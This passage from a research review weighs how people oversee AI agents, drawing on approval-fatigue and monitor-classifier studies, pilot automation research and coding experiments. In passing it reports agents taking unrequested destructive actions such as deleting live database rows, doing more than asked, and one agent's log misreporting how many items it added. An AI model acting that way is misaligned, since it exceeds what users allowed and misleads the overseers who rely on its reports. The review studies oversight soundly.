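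There is much less evidence about accountability in a partnership. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins) reports on 40 people who played a game in which they and an automated agent shared resources. Half expected an interview about their decisions afterwards, and the others believed that nobody was collecting data. Those who expected an interview shared more with the agent. But cooperating with an AI is different from catching its mistakes, and someone who expects to explain their decisions might do either.

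Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies give every AI agent a human owner who answers for its work, and set minimum standards for review. Naming an owner may achieve little if nobody asks that person to explain the work. Wilkins cites a review of experiments on human decisions, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know who their audience will be. So the finance department could warn managers, before they open the draft, that someone will pick a few lines at random and ask what evidence supports them. A manager who expects that question has a reason to open the contracts folder, whether the company calls its system a tool, an employee or a teammate.

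## Which stance keeps attention up over a long session

People who expect to be questioned about their work have a reason to check it closely, but their attention may still fade over a long session. Commanding and collaborating make different demands on attention. A commander either approves the AI's actions one by one or lets it run and watches for trouble, while a collaborator does some of the work and checks what the AI did. Researchers have studied all of these tasks, but almost never in the same experiment, so comparing the stances means relying on studies that also differ in other ways.

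### Approving actions one at a time

Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an automated classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

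Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the classifier with human approval. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed the text of one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

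People stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate didn't change with session length, which suggests that later commands weren't harder to recognise as dangerous.

The drop from 17% to 5% looks like a vigilance decrement, but it accounts for very few of the misses. If the testers had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved 874. Most people who let the command through would probably have done so even when fresh, so shorter sessions would help only a little.

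Anthropic didn't report how often testers rejected harmless prompts (the false-alarm rate), so we also can't tell whether they stopped reading or only became readier to approve. Suppose they started out rejecting 3% of harmless prompts, which is how often ordinary Claude Code users reject requests for single actions (they reject plans far more often). If that rate held steady, the testers' sensitivity (d′) fell from about 0.9 early in a session to about 0.2 after 50 prompts, which is barely better than approving at random. If the rate instead fell to about 0.5%, d′ stayed at 0.9 and the testers only became readier to approve.

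Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The artificial setting could have skewed the result in either direction. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose by approving a command that deletes files. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder.

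Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This difference makes it less likely that the experiment's result came from bored testers, but people choose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

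Anthropic also benefits when people stop approving actions by hand, because it sells the agent's work and the agent stops less often. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real". But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

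Adding a human approver as a backup to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers stopped only six of the 116 that auto mode let through. They stopped 5% of the commands that auto mode missed and 15% of the ones it blocked, which suggests that people and the classifier tend to find the same commands hard to spot.

No group in the experiment collaborated with the agent by planning the work or arguing about its next step. The result therefore shows that approving single actions holds attention poorly, but not that collaborating holds it better. We can also learn little from it about operators, who direct the work as it takes shape.

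### Pilots who had to give consent

Researchers studied airline pilots in a similar role decades earlier. Pilots have more training and more reason to care than programmers testing someone else's software, who might be unusually careless. Under "management by consent", an automated system proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator agrees.

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, of one of two kinds described in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the clearance itself makes no sense, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is reasonable,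 but the automation does more or less than the pilot expected, or acts in an unexpected way.

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so didn't stop the automation. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes why extra actions are so hard to notice. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check only the instruments that would confirm what they expect to happen. On some aircraft, for example, changing the landing runway in the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits the crew entered earlier. A pilot who expects only the runway to change has no reason to look at the altitudes.

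A manager could make the same mistake with the budget. Suppose the manager asks the AI to raise travel spending by 2%, and the AI also renews every supplier contract. The manager is attentive but checks only the travel line, sees the right figure and approves the budget without noticing the renewals.

The pilots' difficulty differs from the testers'. The dangerous command appeared in plain text in the prompt, so testers only had to read and recognise it. Pilots had to predict what the aircraft would do after they consented. Rest breaks might help someone who has stopped reading, but they won't show a pilot what a flight computer is about to delete. Olson and Sarter blame the misses on poor feedback from the automation and on pilots' difficulty knowing what to expect from it.

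Giving pilots less to do also weakened their oversight. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, pilots using a system that loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers automatically knew less about the aircraft's current state than pilots who entered them by hand. They were also less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, they were slower to intervene, and some wasted time looking for a fault in the autopilot. Entering the numbers by hand had apparently kept the altitude in the other pilots' minds.

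Wariness doesn't help much unless it is directed at something specific. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that pilots' low trust in automation was associated with poor detection, as was high trust in air traffic control.

### Watching and stepping in

Many people who use agents stop approving each action and let the agent run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

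Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users still command Claude, but in a less tedious and more attentive way.

That may be true, but the interruption rate doesn't show that people catch more errors. Anthropic had a model sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause:

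| Why people interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the 32% clearly includes corrections, but it also includes people who remembered something they should have said at the start. If that share is the same for new and experienced users, new users supply context or corrections in about 1.6% of turns and experienced users in about 2.9%.

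We would also need to know how many errors there were to catch. Suppose that every one of those interventions stops an error, and that the agent makes an error in 4% of turns on new users' easy jobs and 10% of turns on experienced users' hard ones. New users would then catch 40% of errors and experienced users 29%, although experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often. These error rates are invented, but Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on more challenging tasks that need more human input.

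Approving and interrupting are also partly substitutes. People who approve each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, but once they turn the prompts off, they can only interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise somewhat after that change even if people paid no more attention than before. The people who reach 750 sessions are the ones who kept using the product, and they may have been better at supervising it from the beginning.

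We can't tell how closely people are watching from how often they step in. Between August and December 2025, interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as a sign that people needed to step in less, and the rise in interruptions among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both explanations are plausible, so either a rise or a fall can be good news.

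Attention also depends on how long the work lasts. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a person watching a typical turn has little time to lose focus. But by January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and Anthropic can't see whether anyone was at the screen. By June, a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off.

An agent can reduce the need for constant watching by asking for attention. Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping is to offer a choice between approaches. Offering a choice is closer to collaboration than asking for approval, because the person has to compare options rather than just permit one. In writing about aviation, Barshi cites a similar idea from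 Dekker and Woods, who describe some automation as "strong, silent, and wrong" and ask designers to at least eliminate the silence.

However, an AI agent can ask only about what it identifies as uncertain. The AI that copied twelve maintenance payments from last year's accounts did not identify them as uncertain, so it would have asked the manager about something else. A manager who comes to rely on the agent's questions may assume the work is correct when there are none, which is a form of automation bias.

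Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, treats real-time monitoring as necessary but limited. It also recommends steering (setting an agent's task, constraints and permissions before it starts) and auditing its actions afterwards. Neither requires watching a running agent, so a person can do both when rested.

### Checking after a partner

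If watching is dull, taking part in the work might keep people alert. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested a simple version of this in an experiment on social loafing. They had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some students worked alone. The others worked in a team with an industrial robot arm, which inspected each board first and marked the defects it found. (The robot only pretended to inspect anything, and the researchers had placed its marks in advance.)

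Everyone saw the same 320 images, in four blocks with 24 defects each. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks, then missed five in the last. The students had been searching for about an hour when they reached these five. Those who worked alone found 4.2 of the five on average, and those who worked after the robot found 3.3.

Surprisingly, both groups searched equally hard by every measure the researchers had. The images were blurred except inside a small window, which the students moved with a mouse, so the software could log how much of each board they uncovered. Both groups uncovered about 90%. Both also sped up, from around 19 seconds an image in the first block to 11 in the last, and the time they spent didn't differ significantly between the groups. Students in both groups said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task.

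Cymek and colleagues suggest that the robot's partners looked at the defects without really taking them in. They compare this with an earlier experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). In that experiment, people working with an automated aid opened the information they needed to detect an error, missed the error anyway, and couldn't say afterwards what the information was.

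This makes oversight hard to measure from activity logs. A company that recorded how long managers spent on each line of the budget might see no difference between a manager who was thinking about the figures and one who wasn't.

Another explanation is that the students saw faint scratches but assumed the robot would have marked any that mattered. In that case, they paid just as much attention but needed a more obvious flaw before marking a part as defective. Cymek and colleagues didn't report how often people marked parts without defects as defective, which would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

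The evidence is also fairly weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted that the team would do worse. But with 42 people and five defects, the result needs repeating. An earlier study with a robot, in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls, found no difference in performance between working alone and working in a team.

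Even if the loss is real, the team did far better than either member would have alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If nobody removed a correct mark, the results are as follows.

| Who inspected the boards | Defects missed, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| A person alone | About 19 |
| The robot alone | 5 |
| The robot, then a person (observed) | About 1.7 |
| The robot, then a person as attentive as someone working alone | About 0.8 |

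A factory would benefit from the robot, but it would be wrong to expect a person's second check to work as well as the same person's check would alone. About twice as many defects got through as that assumption predicts. For a person whose job is to catch the robot's mistakes, the relevant figure is the share of those mistakes caught, which was 66% instead of 85%.

The experiment doesn't show that partnership caused the loss. The robot had been right about 72 defects in a row, and students might have become just as complacent about an inspection "tool" with the same record. The partnership also wasn't very close, because a partition separated the students from the robot and they couldn't discuss anything with it. A partner that answered questions might have kept them thinking, or given them more reason to relax. Cymek and Manzey had found a similar problem with human partners in 2022. People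 who checked chemical products after a nearly perfect colleague checked less often as time went on, and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

### What kind of involvement holds attention

A person can click through every prompt or search every board without thinking much about what is there. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, offer an explanation. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored knowledge, and varied how much control people kept. After the system failed, people with poor awareness of the situation took longer to make decisions. Keeping more control reduced the loss of awareness. They conclude that the most likely cause of this loss was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people took in decisions made for them instead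 of working them out.

This fits the case of the pilots, who lost track of their altitude when a computer loaded it for them. It also seems to favour collaboration, because someone who collaborates with the AI keeps making decisions, though later experiments complicate that conclusion.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count supervising, monitoring, and accepting or rejecting a machine's actions as ways of being out of the loop, because none of them involves direct control. They had 30 students play a simulation in which the goal was to eliminate as many coloured boxes as possible before they reached the centre of the screen. The researchers compared ten ways of dividing the work between student and computer, from fully manual to fully automatic. At random moments, they either handed control back to the student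 for a minute to see how well the student recovered, or froze the screen and asked what was happening.

People handled the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They did worse when they and the computer generated options together. In a further report on these levels of automation, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber found that generating options jointly led to worse performance than leaving it to either the person or the computer alone. This is a problem for the collaborative stance, which depends on people and machines proposing ideas to each other. Kaber and Endsley suspected that generating strategies had overloaded people. But the boxes moved quickly, so the result may not apply to a manager who has a whole afternoon to consider each suggestion.

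Command can also fail to keep people attentive. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk in London in 2000, Endsley reported that people were slowest to recover from a failure when they could queue tasks in advance for the machine. They had made all their decisions beforehand and then had little to do, much like a manager who writes one instruction and leaves for a meeting. Making decisions seems to hold people's attention only while they are still making them.

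One result in the 1999 report doesn't fully agree with Endsley and Kiris. People were more aware of the situation when the computer chose among the options, even though this left them with fewer decisions. Their workload was also lower, which may have freed them to look around. Olson describes a similar trade-off in the cockpit, where people perform poorly with either too much or too little to do. Automation tends to make this worse because it gives pilots less to do during the quiet cruise and more to program during the busy descent. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence that medium levels of automation keep people involved "somewhat mixed".

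These experiments also provide limited evidence about long sessions. Kaber and Endsley's trials lasted ten minutes each, and the automation failed only by handing control back to the student, so nobody had to notice an unannounced mistake. The inspection experiment lasted more than an hour, but the robot's planned misses all came near the end, so the results can't show when the students' attention began to slip.

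A collaborator also hears the AI's opinions, and a confident opinion can lead the person to check less, even if the two officially share every decision. In *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994), people examined fewer pieces of information when an automated decision maker expressed high confidence, and were more likely to accept a wrong decision.

The available evidence suggests that people stay most attentive when they have to work something out for themselves during the task, at a pace they can manage. They might predict what the AI will do next, choose between real alternatives or do part of the work by hand. Approving actions one at a time holds attention poorly, as does queuing up orders and leaving. Reviewing a partner's finished work is better, but people search it less well than they would alone. Collaboration leads people to work things out more often because it gives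 them a share of the decisions, but operators who command step by step do so too.

The budget manager could open the contracts folder and work out next year's maintenance cost before looking at the AI's figure. The collaborating manager might do this as part of the afternoon's work, while the commanding manager would have to plan for it. Neither can do it for all sixty lines. Endsley (2018) warns in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information. A manager whose last eleven budgets were fine will therefore probably check fewer lines this way each year. Choosing some of the lines at random would at least maintain the habit, and would sometimes pick out one that nobody had thought to doubt.

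## Which stance finds more errors in finished work

A manager can stay alert and still sign a budget that mistakenly lists twelve maintenance payments. None of the studies below directly compared how many such errors people find under each stance. They do show that going back and forth with an AI can look like checking its work even when the person checks little of it.

### Questioning the AI over several turns

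For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week, each with several exchanges. A model checked each one for 11 user behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use, such as clarifying a goal, verifying a fact or questioning Claude's reasoning.

In 86% of the conversations, users built on earlier answers to refine their work, which Anthropic calls iteration. Users who iterated were 5.6 times as likely as those who didn't to question Claude's reasoning, and 4 times as likely to point out missing context. They also showed twice as many of the other behaviours on average (2.67 compared with 1.33).

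These figures seem to favour collaboration, but part of the association comes from the definitions. For example, a message telling Claude that it has overlooked a contract can count both as iterating on its first answer and as spotting missing context.

Longer conversations also give people more chances to do anything at all. Anthropic recorded each behaviour as present or absent in the whole conversation, so one sceptical message out of thirty was enough. If a user questions the reasoning in a share p of messages, and each message is independent, the chance that a conversation with n messages from the user contains at least one such question is

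1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If all users question the reasoning in the same 2% of their messages, they will do so at least once in about 4% of two-message conversations and 15% of eight-message ones. Users in the longer conversations would seem nearly four times as sceptical, despite questioning the reasoning at the same rate per message. Length alone could explain the whole 5.6-fold difference only if the iterated conversations had at least about 5.6 times as many messages as the others. Anthropic doesn't report how long the conversations were.

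The data are also correlational, as Anthropic points out. Someone drafting a legal argument may both write more messages and question more answers than someone planning a dinner. Persuading the dinner planner to write more messages wouldn't necessarily make them question more answers.

Anthropic looked separately at 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced something such as a document, an app or code. These are the closest to our example of the manager's budget. The table shows how users behaved differently in these conversations than in the others.

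| Behaviour | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Iterating | +9.7 |
| Questioning the reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |

Users iterated in about 94% of these conversations, but all three kinds of scrutiny were less common than in other conversations. Iteration doesn't guarantee scrutiny, since a manager can repeatedly ask for shorter notes and wider columns without asking where the maintenance figure came from.

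Anthropic suggests that people may question polished work less because it looks finished. But they may also have checked it outside the conversation, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague, and some tasks may have depended more on appearance than on facts. The index counts behaviours, not errors found, so challenging a correct figure counts the same as challenging a false one.

### Checks that couldn't have found the error

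The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is more informative about detection because the researchers knew where the errors were. The 36 participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, and the researchers traced how far people got with each one.

| Stage reached | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
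| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check.)

The largest drop-off came where people checked the work but checked nothing relevant. In 23 cases, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning an example they already had or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for.

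One task shows why that often fails. Participants had to produce a function that added up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or running a sensible test of cancelled charges wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. But anyone who tested a charge followed by an equal refund would see a balance equal to the full charge instead of zero.

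When people did produce a result that exposed the defect, they fixed it in 26 of 35 cases, so most of the difficulty was in working out what to test. Neither stance solves that problem by itself. A commander may run the standard tests and approve the code. A collaborator may ask the agent to write more tests, but an agent that left refunds out of the code may also leave them out of the tests.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also went without typing for more of that time (62% compared with 43%). Multiplying these averages gives roughly 6.7 minutes without typing when they fixed the defect and 2.5 when they missed it, while typing time differed by less than a minute. The researchers think participants may have used the pauses to read the code or think about the requirements.

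The extra minutes could be partly a result of finding the defect, because people who found it then had to fix it, and they may have spent some of the pauses waiting for the agent to do so. The longer times therefore don't show that making everyone spend ten minutes would work.

Halfway through the experiment, participants saw which of their first three solutions had failed. In the second half, they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checking (91% of cases, compared with 92%), but their checks exposed the defect more often (57%, compared with 42%). Practice could explain some of the improvement, which a count of checks would not have shown.

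People's confidence wasn't a useful warning of missed defects either. In the first half, it averaged 4.30 out of 5 when they fixed a defect and 4.12 when they didn't.

People fixed 50% of silent defects right after the agent had visibly failed, but only 9% when the agent had completed one task correctly in between, a figure that comes from just six people. Overall, they fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

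If the brief improvement is real, it could help collaborators, who see an AI's small slips as they happen and are reminded each time that it can be wrong. A commander who receives only the corrected final version gets no such reminders. But nobody in the experiment was assigned to either stance, so this is only a guess.

Programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents, which had no measurable association with success. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The choice of defects mattered even more, since people fixed 8% of them in one task and 75% in another. The overall rate of 39% is therefore weak evidence of how often programmers miss defects in general.

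People also miss errors when the software gives them several ways to take part. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 technology workers used an agent that browses the web. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical trouble, the person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten lists of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to an order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

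In later tests, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to judge finished answers. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A reasonable process is some evidence of a good answer, but the agent can still carry out one of the steps badly. Asking an AI how it reached a figure exposes an error only if the person checks the individual steps.

A chat may not be a good place to check finished work. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people judged whether an agent had completed several tasks correctly. On the hardest task, two of the six people using a workflow view identified the error, while nobody using a chat view did. These numbers are tiny, but they are a reason not to assume that a conversation record is easy to check.

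### Delegating the whole job or one step at a time

The strongest-looking evidence for staying involved comes from *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), an observational study of 19 professional developers using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They tried to resolve 33 real issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in open-source projects they had worked on before. Some gave the agent the whole issue at once, while others divided it into steps and assigned them one at a time.

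| | Whole issue at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 38% | 83% |
| Average prompts per issue | 7.0 | 11.0 |

The difference is large, but it is in task success, not error detection. Kumar and colleagues counted an issue as resolved if the developer was satisfied with the code, even if some final setup or testing remained. An issue would therefore count as resolved even if a satisfied developer had overlooked a silent defect, and in the other experiment, the programmers who missed defects were usually very satisfied with their work.

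Good oversight could even lower the score on this measure, because a developer who tests a fix and finds a flaw has a reason to be dissatisfied. Developers who debugged or tested by hand resolved 53% of their issues, compared with 60% for those who didn't. People also have more reason to test a fix that already looks doubtful, so the lower rate doesn't mean testing is useless.

The developers chose their own approach, and only 29 issues counted toward the success rates. One developer preferred to hand over small, self-contained issues whole and to guide the agent through more complicated ones. If others did the same, the step-by-step group had harder issues, and its real advantage could be larger than the measured one. But people who know a project well may find it easier both to divide up an issue and to resolve it by any method.

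Working in steps could plausibly help people find errors, because they have less to read at a time and can catch an early mistake before later work depends on it. If our manager built the budget one category at a time, the twelve maintenance payments would appear almost alone on the screen. But they would still look normal, and if no step involved looking up the contracts, the manager could approve every step and still miss the mistake.

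The study is also mostly a comparison of two ways of giving orders, one closer to the operator's role and the other closer to the approver's, rather than of commanding and collaborating. The developers who worked in steps decided what the steps were, and the agent carried them out. Across the study, developers saw the agent more as an assistant than as a colleague, and it rarely discussed the problem with them. One complained that whenever they called a change wrong, the agent just reversed it.

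One developer worked more collaboratively, asking the agent leading questions, such as whether a change might have negative consequences, instead of telling it what to change. The developer resolved the issue and also found related problems they hadn't known about. Supporters of collaboration hope for this kind of discovery, but this is only one person's experience.

Other developers mix the stances deliberately. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) found in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* that developers mostly think of "collaboration" as dividing a job into steps for the person, steps for the agent and steps they do together. People still hold the final responsibility. Such a developer might command the agent while it writes code and argue with it over the design, so a single label for the whole job would not show which part of the work let an error through.

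A second coding study seems to contradict the first. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students used both GitHub Copilot, which suggests code for the user to run and test, and OpenHands, a more independent agent that can edit files and run programs itself. They completed 25% of tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands. Correct solutions also took about half as much of their time with OpenHands (12.5 minutes, compared with 25.1).

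Here the researchers judged whether the code met the task's requirements, so a satisfied student with faulty code didn't count as a success. But a program may have been correct because the agent made no mistakes, rather than because the student found them. The two studies also differ in that the developers all used the same agent in different ways, while the students used two different tools. A more capable agent can produce better work than an assistant even if people get the best results from the agent by working in steps.

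Of the 20 students, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the more independent agent's, though this preference wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Someone who doesn't know what a piece of code does will struggle to see that it does the wrong thing.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested understanding directly by having 54 students build a simple web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code, and half used a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent met more of the requirements but did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

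Among the agent's users, those who accepted its edits automatically averaged 62% on these questions, while those who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%. These groups had only six and seven people, and the second group already knew more about web programming. Even so, this second group understood their code less well than the average chatbot user.

Balepur and colleagues' result suggests that people learn more about a piece of work by doing part of it than by approving it, however carefully they review it. It doesn't show that collaborators detect more mistakes than commanders, because the study didn't plant errors and both groups only sent prompts. Even people who stay involved may do little of the work themselves. The developers in *Sharp Tools* wrote code by hand in 14 of their 33 issues, and in ten of those they only edited the agent's suggestions.

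### When the computer proposes a plan first

An AI partner usually offers an opinion before the person has fully formed one. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied how this affects experts. They asked 30 airline pilots to reroute four simulated flights around bad weather, and randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning system.

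In the first version, pilots drew routes on a map and the computer worked out details such as fuel use and arrival time. In the second, they could also set limits, such as no turbulence, and ask the computer for the shortest route that met them. The third had the same tools, but the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem. The researchers called all three versions cooperative, but the second resembles the commanding stance, and the third is more like working with a partner who makes the first suggestion.

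On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer's first proposal was poor. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it routed the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. A route farther west was safer.

| Version of the system | Chose the poor route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Computer routes on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
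| Immediate proposal | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With so few pilots, the difference between one and four could easily be luck. If the version made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, report results from 30 pilots and 27 flight dispatchers and conclude that a poor early suggestion can strongly influence people to make a poor decision.

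Nine of the ten pilots who received an immediate proposal still worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several plotted the western route and rejected it because its last third might be turbulent. They then went back to the computer's route without giving it the same scrutiny, and didn't consider that the storms beside it might move. At least one of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

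A log of this pilot's activity would look excellent because he compared the routes' fuel use and arrival times, looked at the weather and drew an alternative. But like the programmers who ran generic tests, he checked a lot without examining the assumption that made the plan dangerous.

Taking command didn't reliably solve the problem. When pilots asked the computer for a route with no turbulence or rain, it gave them the poor eastern one. They got the western route only if they allowed a little of each. The request that sounded more cautious led to a riskier plan because the computer relied on a forecast that might be wrong.

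Another flight suggests that drawing a route might help because it gives pilots a reason they wouldn't otherwise have to look closely at the risky part. The ten pilots who drew their own route around a storm had to zoom in to decide where to turn. They saw how close one path came to the storm, and some began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Six of the ten chose a route that stayed farther away. Of the 20 pilots who could get routes from the computer, 18 accepted its route, which passed closer to the storm, mostly after looking only at the national map. Both routes were acceptable on that flight.

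Pilots who planned by hand also chose poor routes. On a third flight, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never looked at the winds. On the Cheyenne flight, one pilot drew a detour that used 24% more fuel than the western route, and another chose the poor eastern route without the computer suggesting it. Layton and colleagues warn that keeping people involved doesn't ensure good solutions.

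These results are consistent with the fact-checking experiments in which people did better when they didn't see the AI's wrong verdict. They give the manager another reason to work out the maintenance cost before looking at the AI's figure. Afterwards, the AI's figure can still help the manager catch their own oversights, such as an easily missed price rise in the contract.

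## Which stance keeps trust in line with how reliable the AI is

How closely a manager checks the AI's figure depends partly on how much the manager trusts the AI. Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire, but the rating is of little use for judging oversight until someone compares it with how often the AI is right.

Suppose a manager uses one AI that gets payroll figures right 95 times out of 100 and another that gets travel forecasts right 60 times out of 100. The manager can't tell correct outputs from incorrect ones by looking, so they accept some at random and work out the rest by hand.

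| AI | Figures accepted, out of 100 | Wrong figures accepted | Right figures redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 80 | 4 | 19 |
| Payroll | 95 | About 5 | About 5 |
| Travel | 80 | 32 | 12 |
| Travel | 95 | 38 | 3 |
| Travel | 60 | 24 | 24 |

Accepting 80 payroll figures is under-reliance, because the manager redoes 19 correct figures to catch one error. Accepting 80 travel figures is over-reliance, because 32 of the 40 errors get through. If the manager became more trusting and accepted 95 figures from each AI, they would avoid about 14 needless checks in payroll and let through at most one more error. In travel, they would avoid nine needless checks but let through six more errors.

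The last row shows why matching trust to reliability isn't enough. A manager who accepts 60 of 100 figures from an AI that is right 60% of the time looks perfectly calibrated, but still accepts 24 wrong figures. Appropriate skepticism means accepting the 60 correct figures and rejecting the other 40, which requires evidence about individual figures, such as the contract.

### What sharing the work does to trust

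Calling a language model a teammate seems to make people trust it more. In *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate* (Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues, 2025), 778 people worked online with a commercially available model, in real time, on a task that required them to depend on each other. The researchers presented the model as either a tool or a teammate. People trusted the "teammate" significantly more and expressed more positive sentiment when they talked with it. Their experience with AI also predicted what they thought of the model.

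Flathmann and colleagues conclude that the teammate label can improve how people see and interact with AI, but in their summary of the results they mention no measure of whether people relied on wrong answers. The label may have made people more willing to accept good answers, bad answers or both, or it may have changed their feelings but not which answers they accepted. The same question remains open for Azhar and Sklar's treasure hunt, in which people trusted the collaborative robot more.

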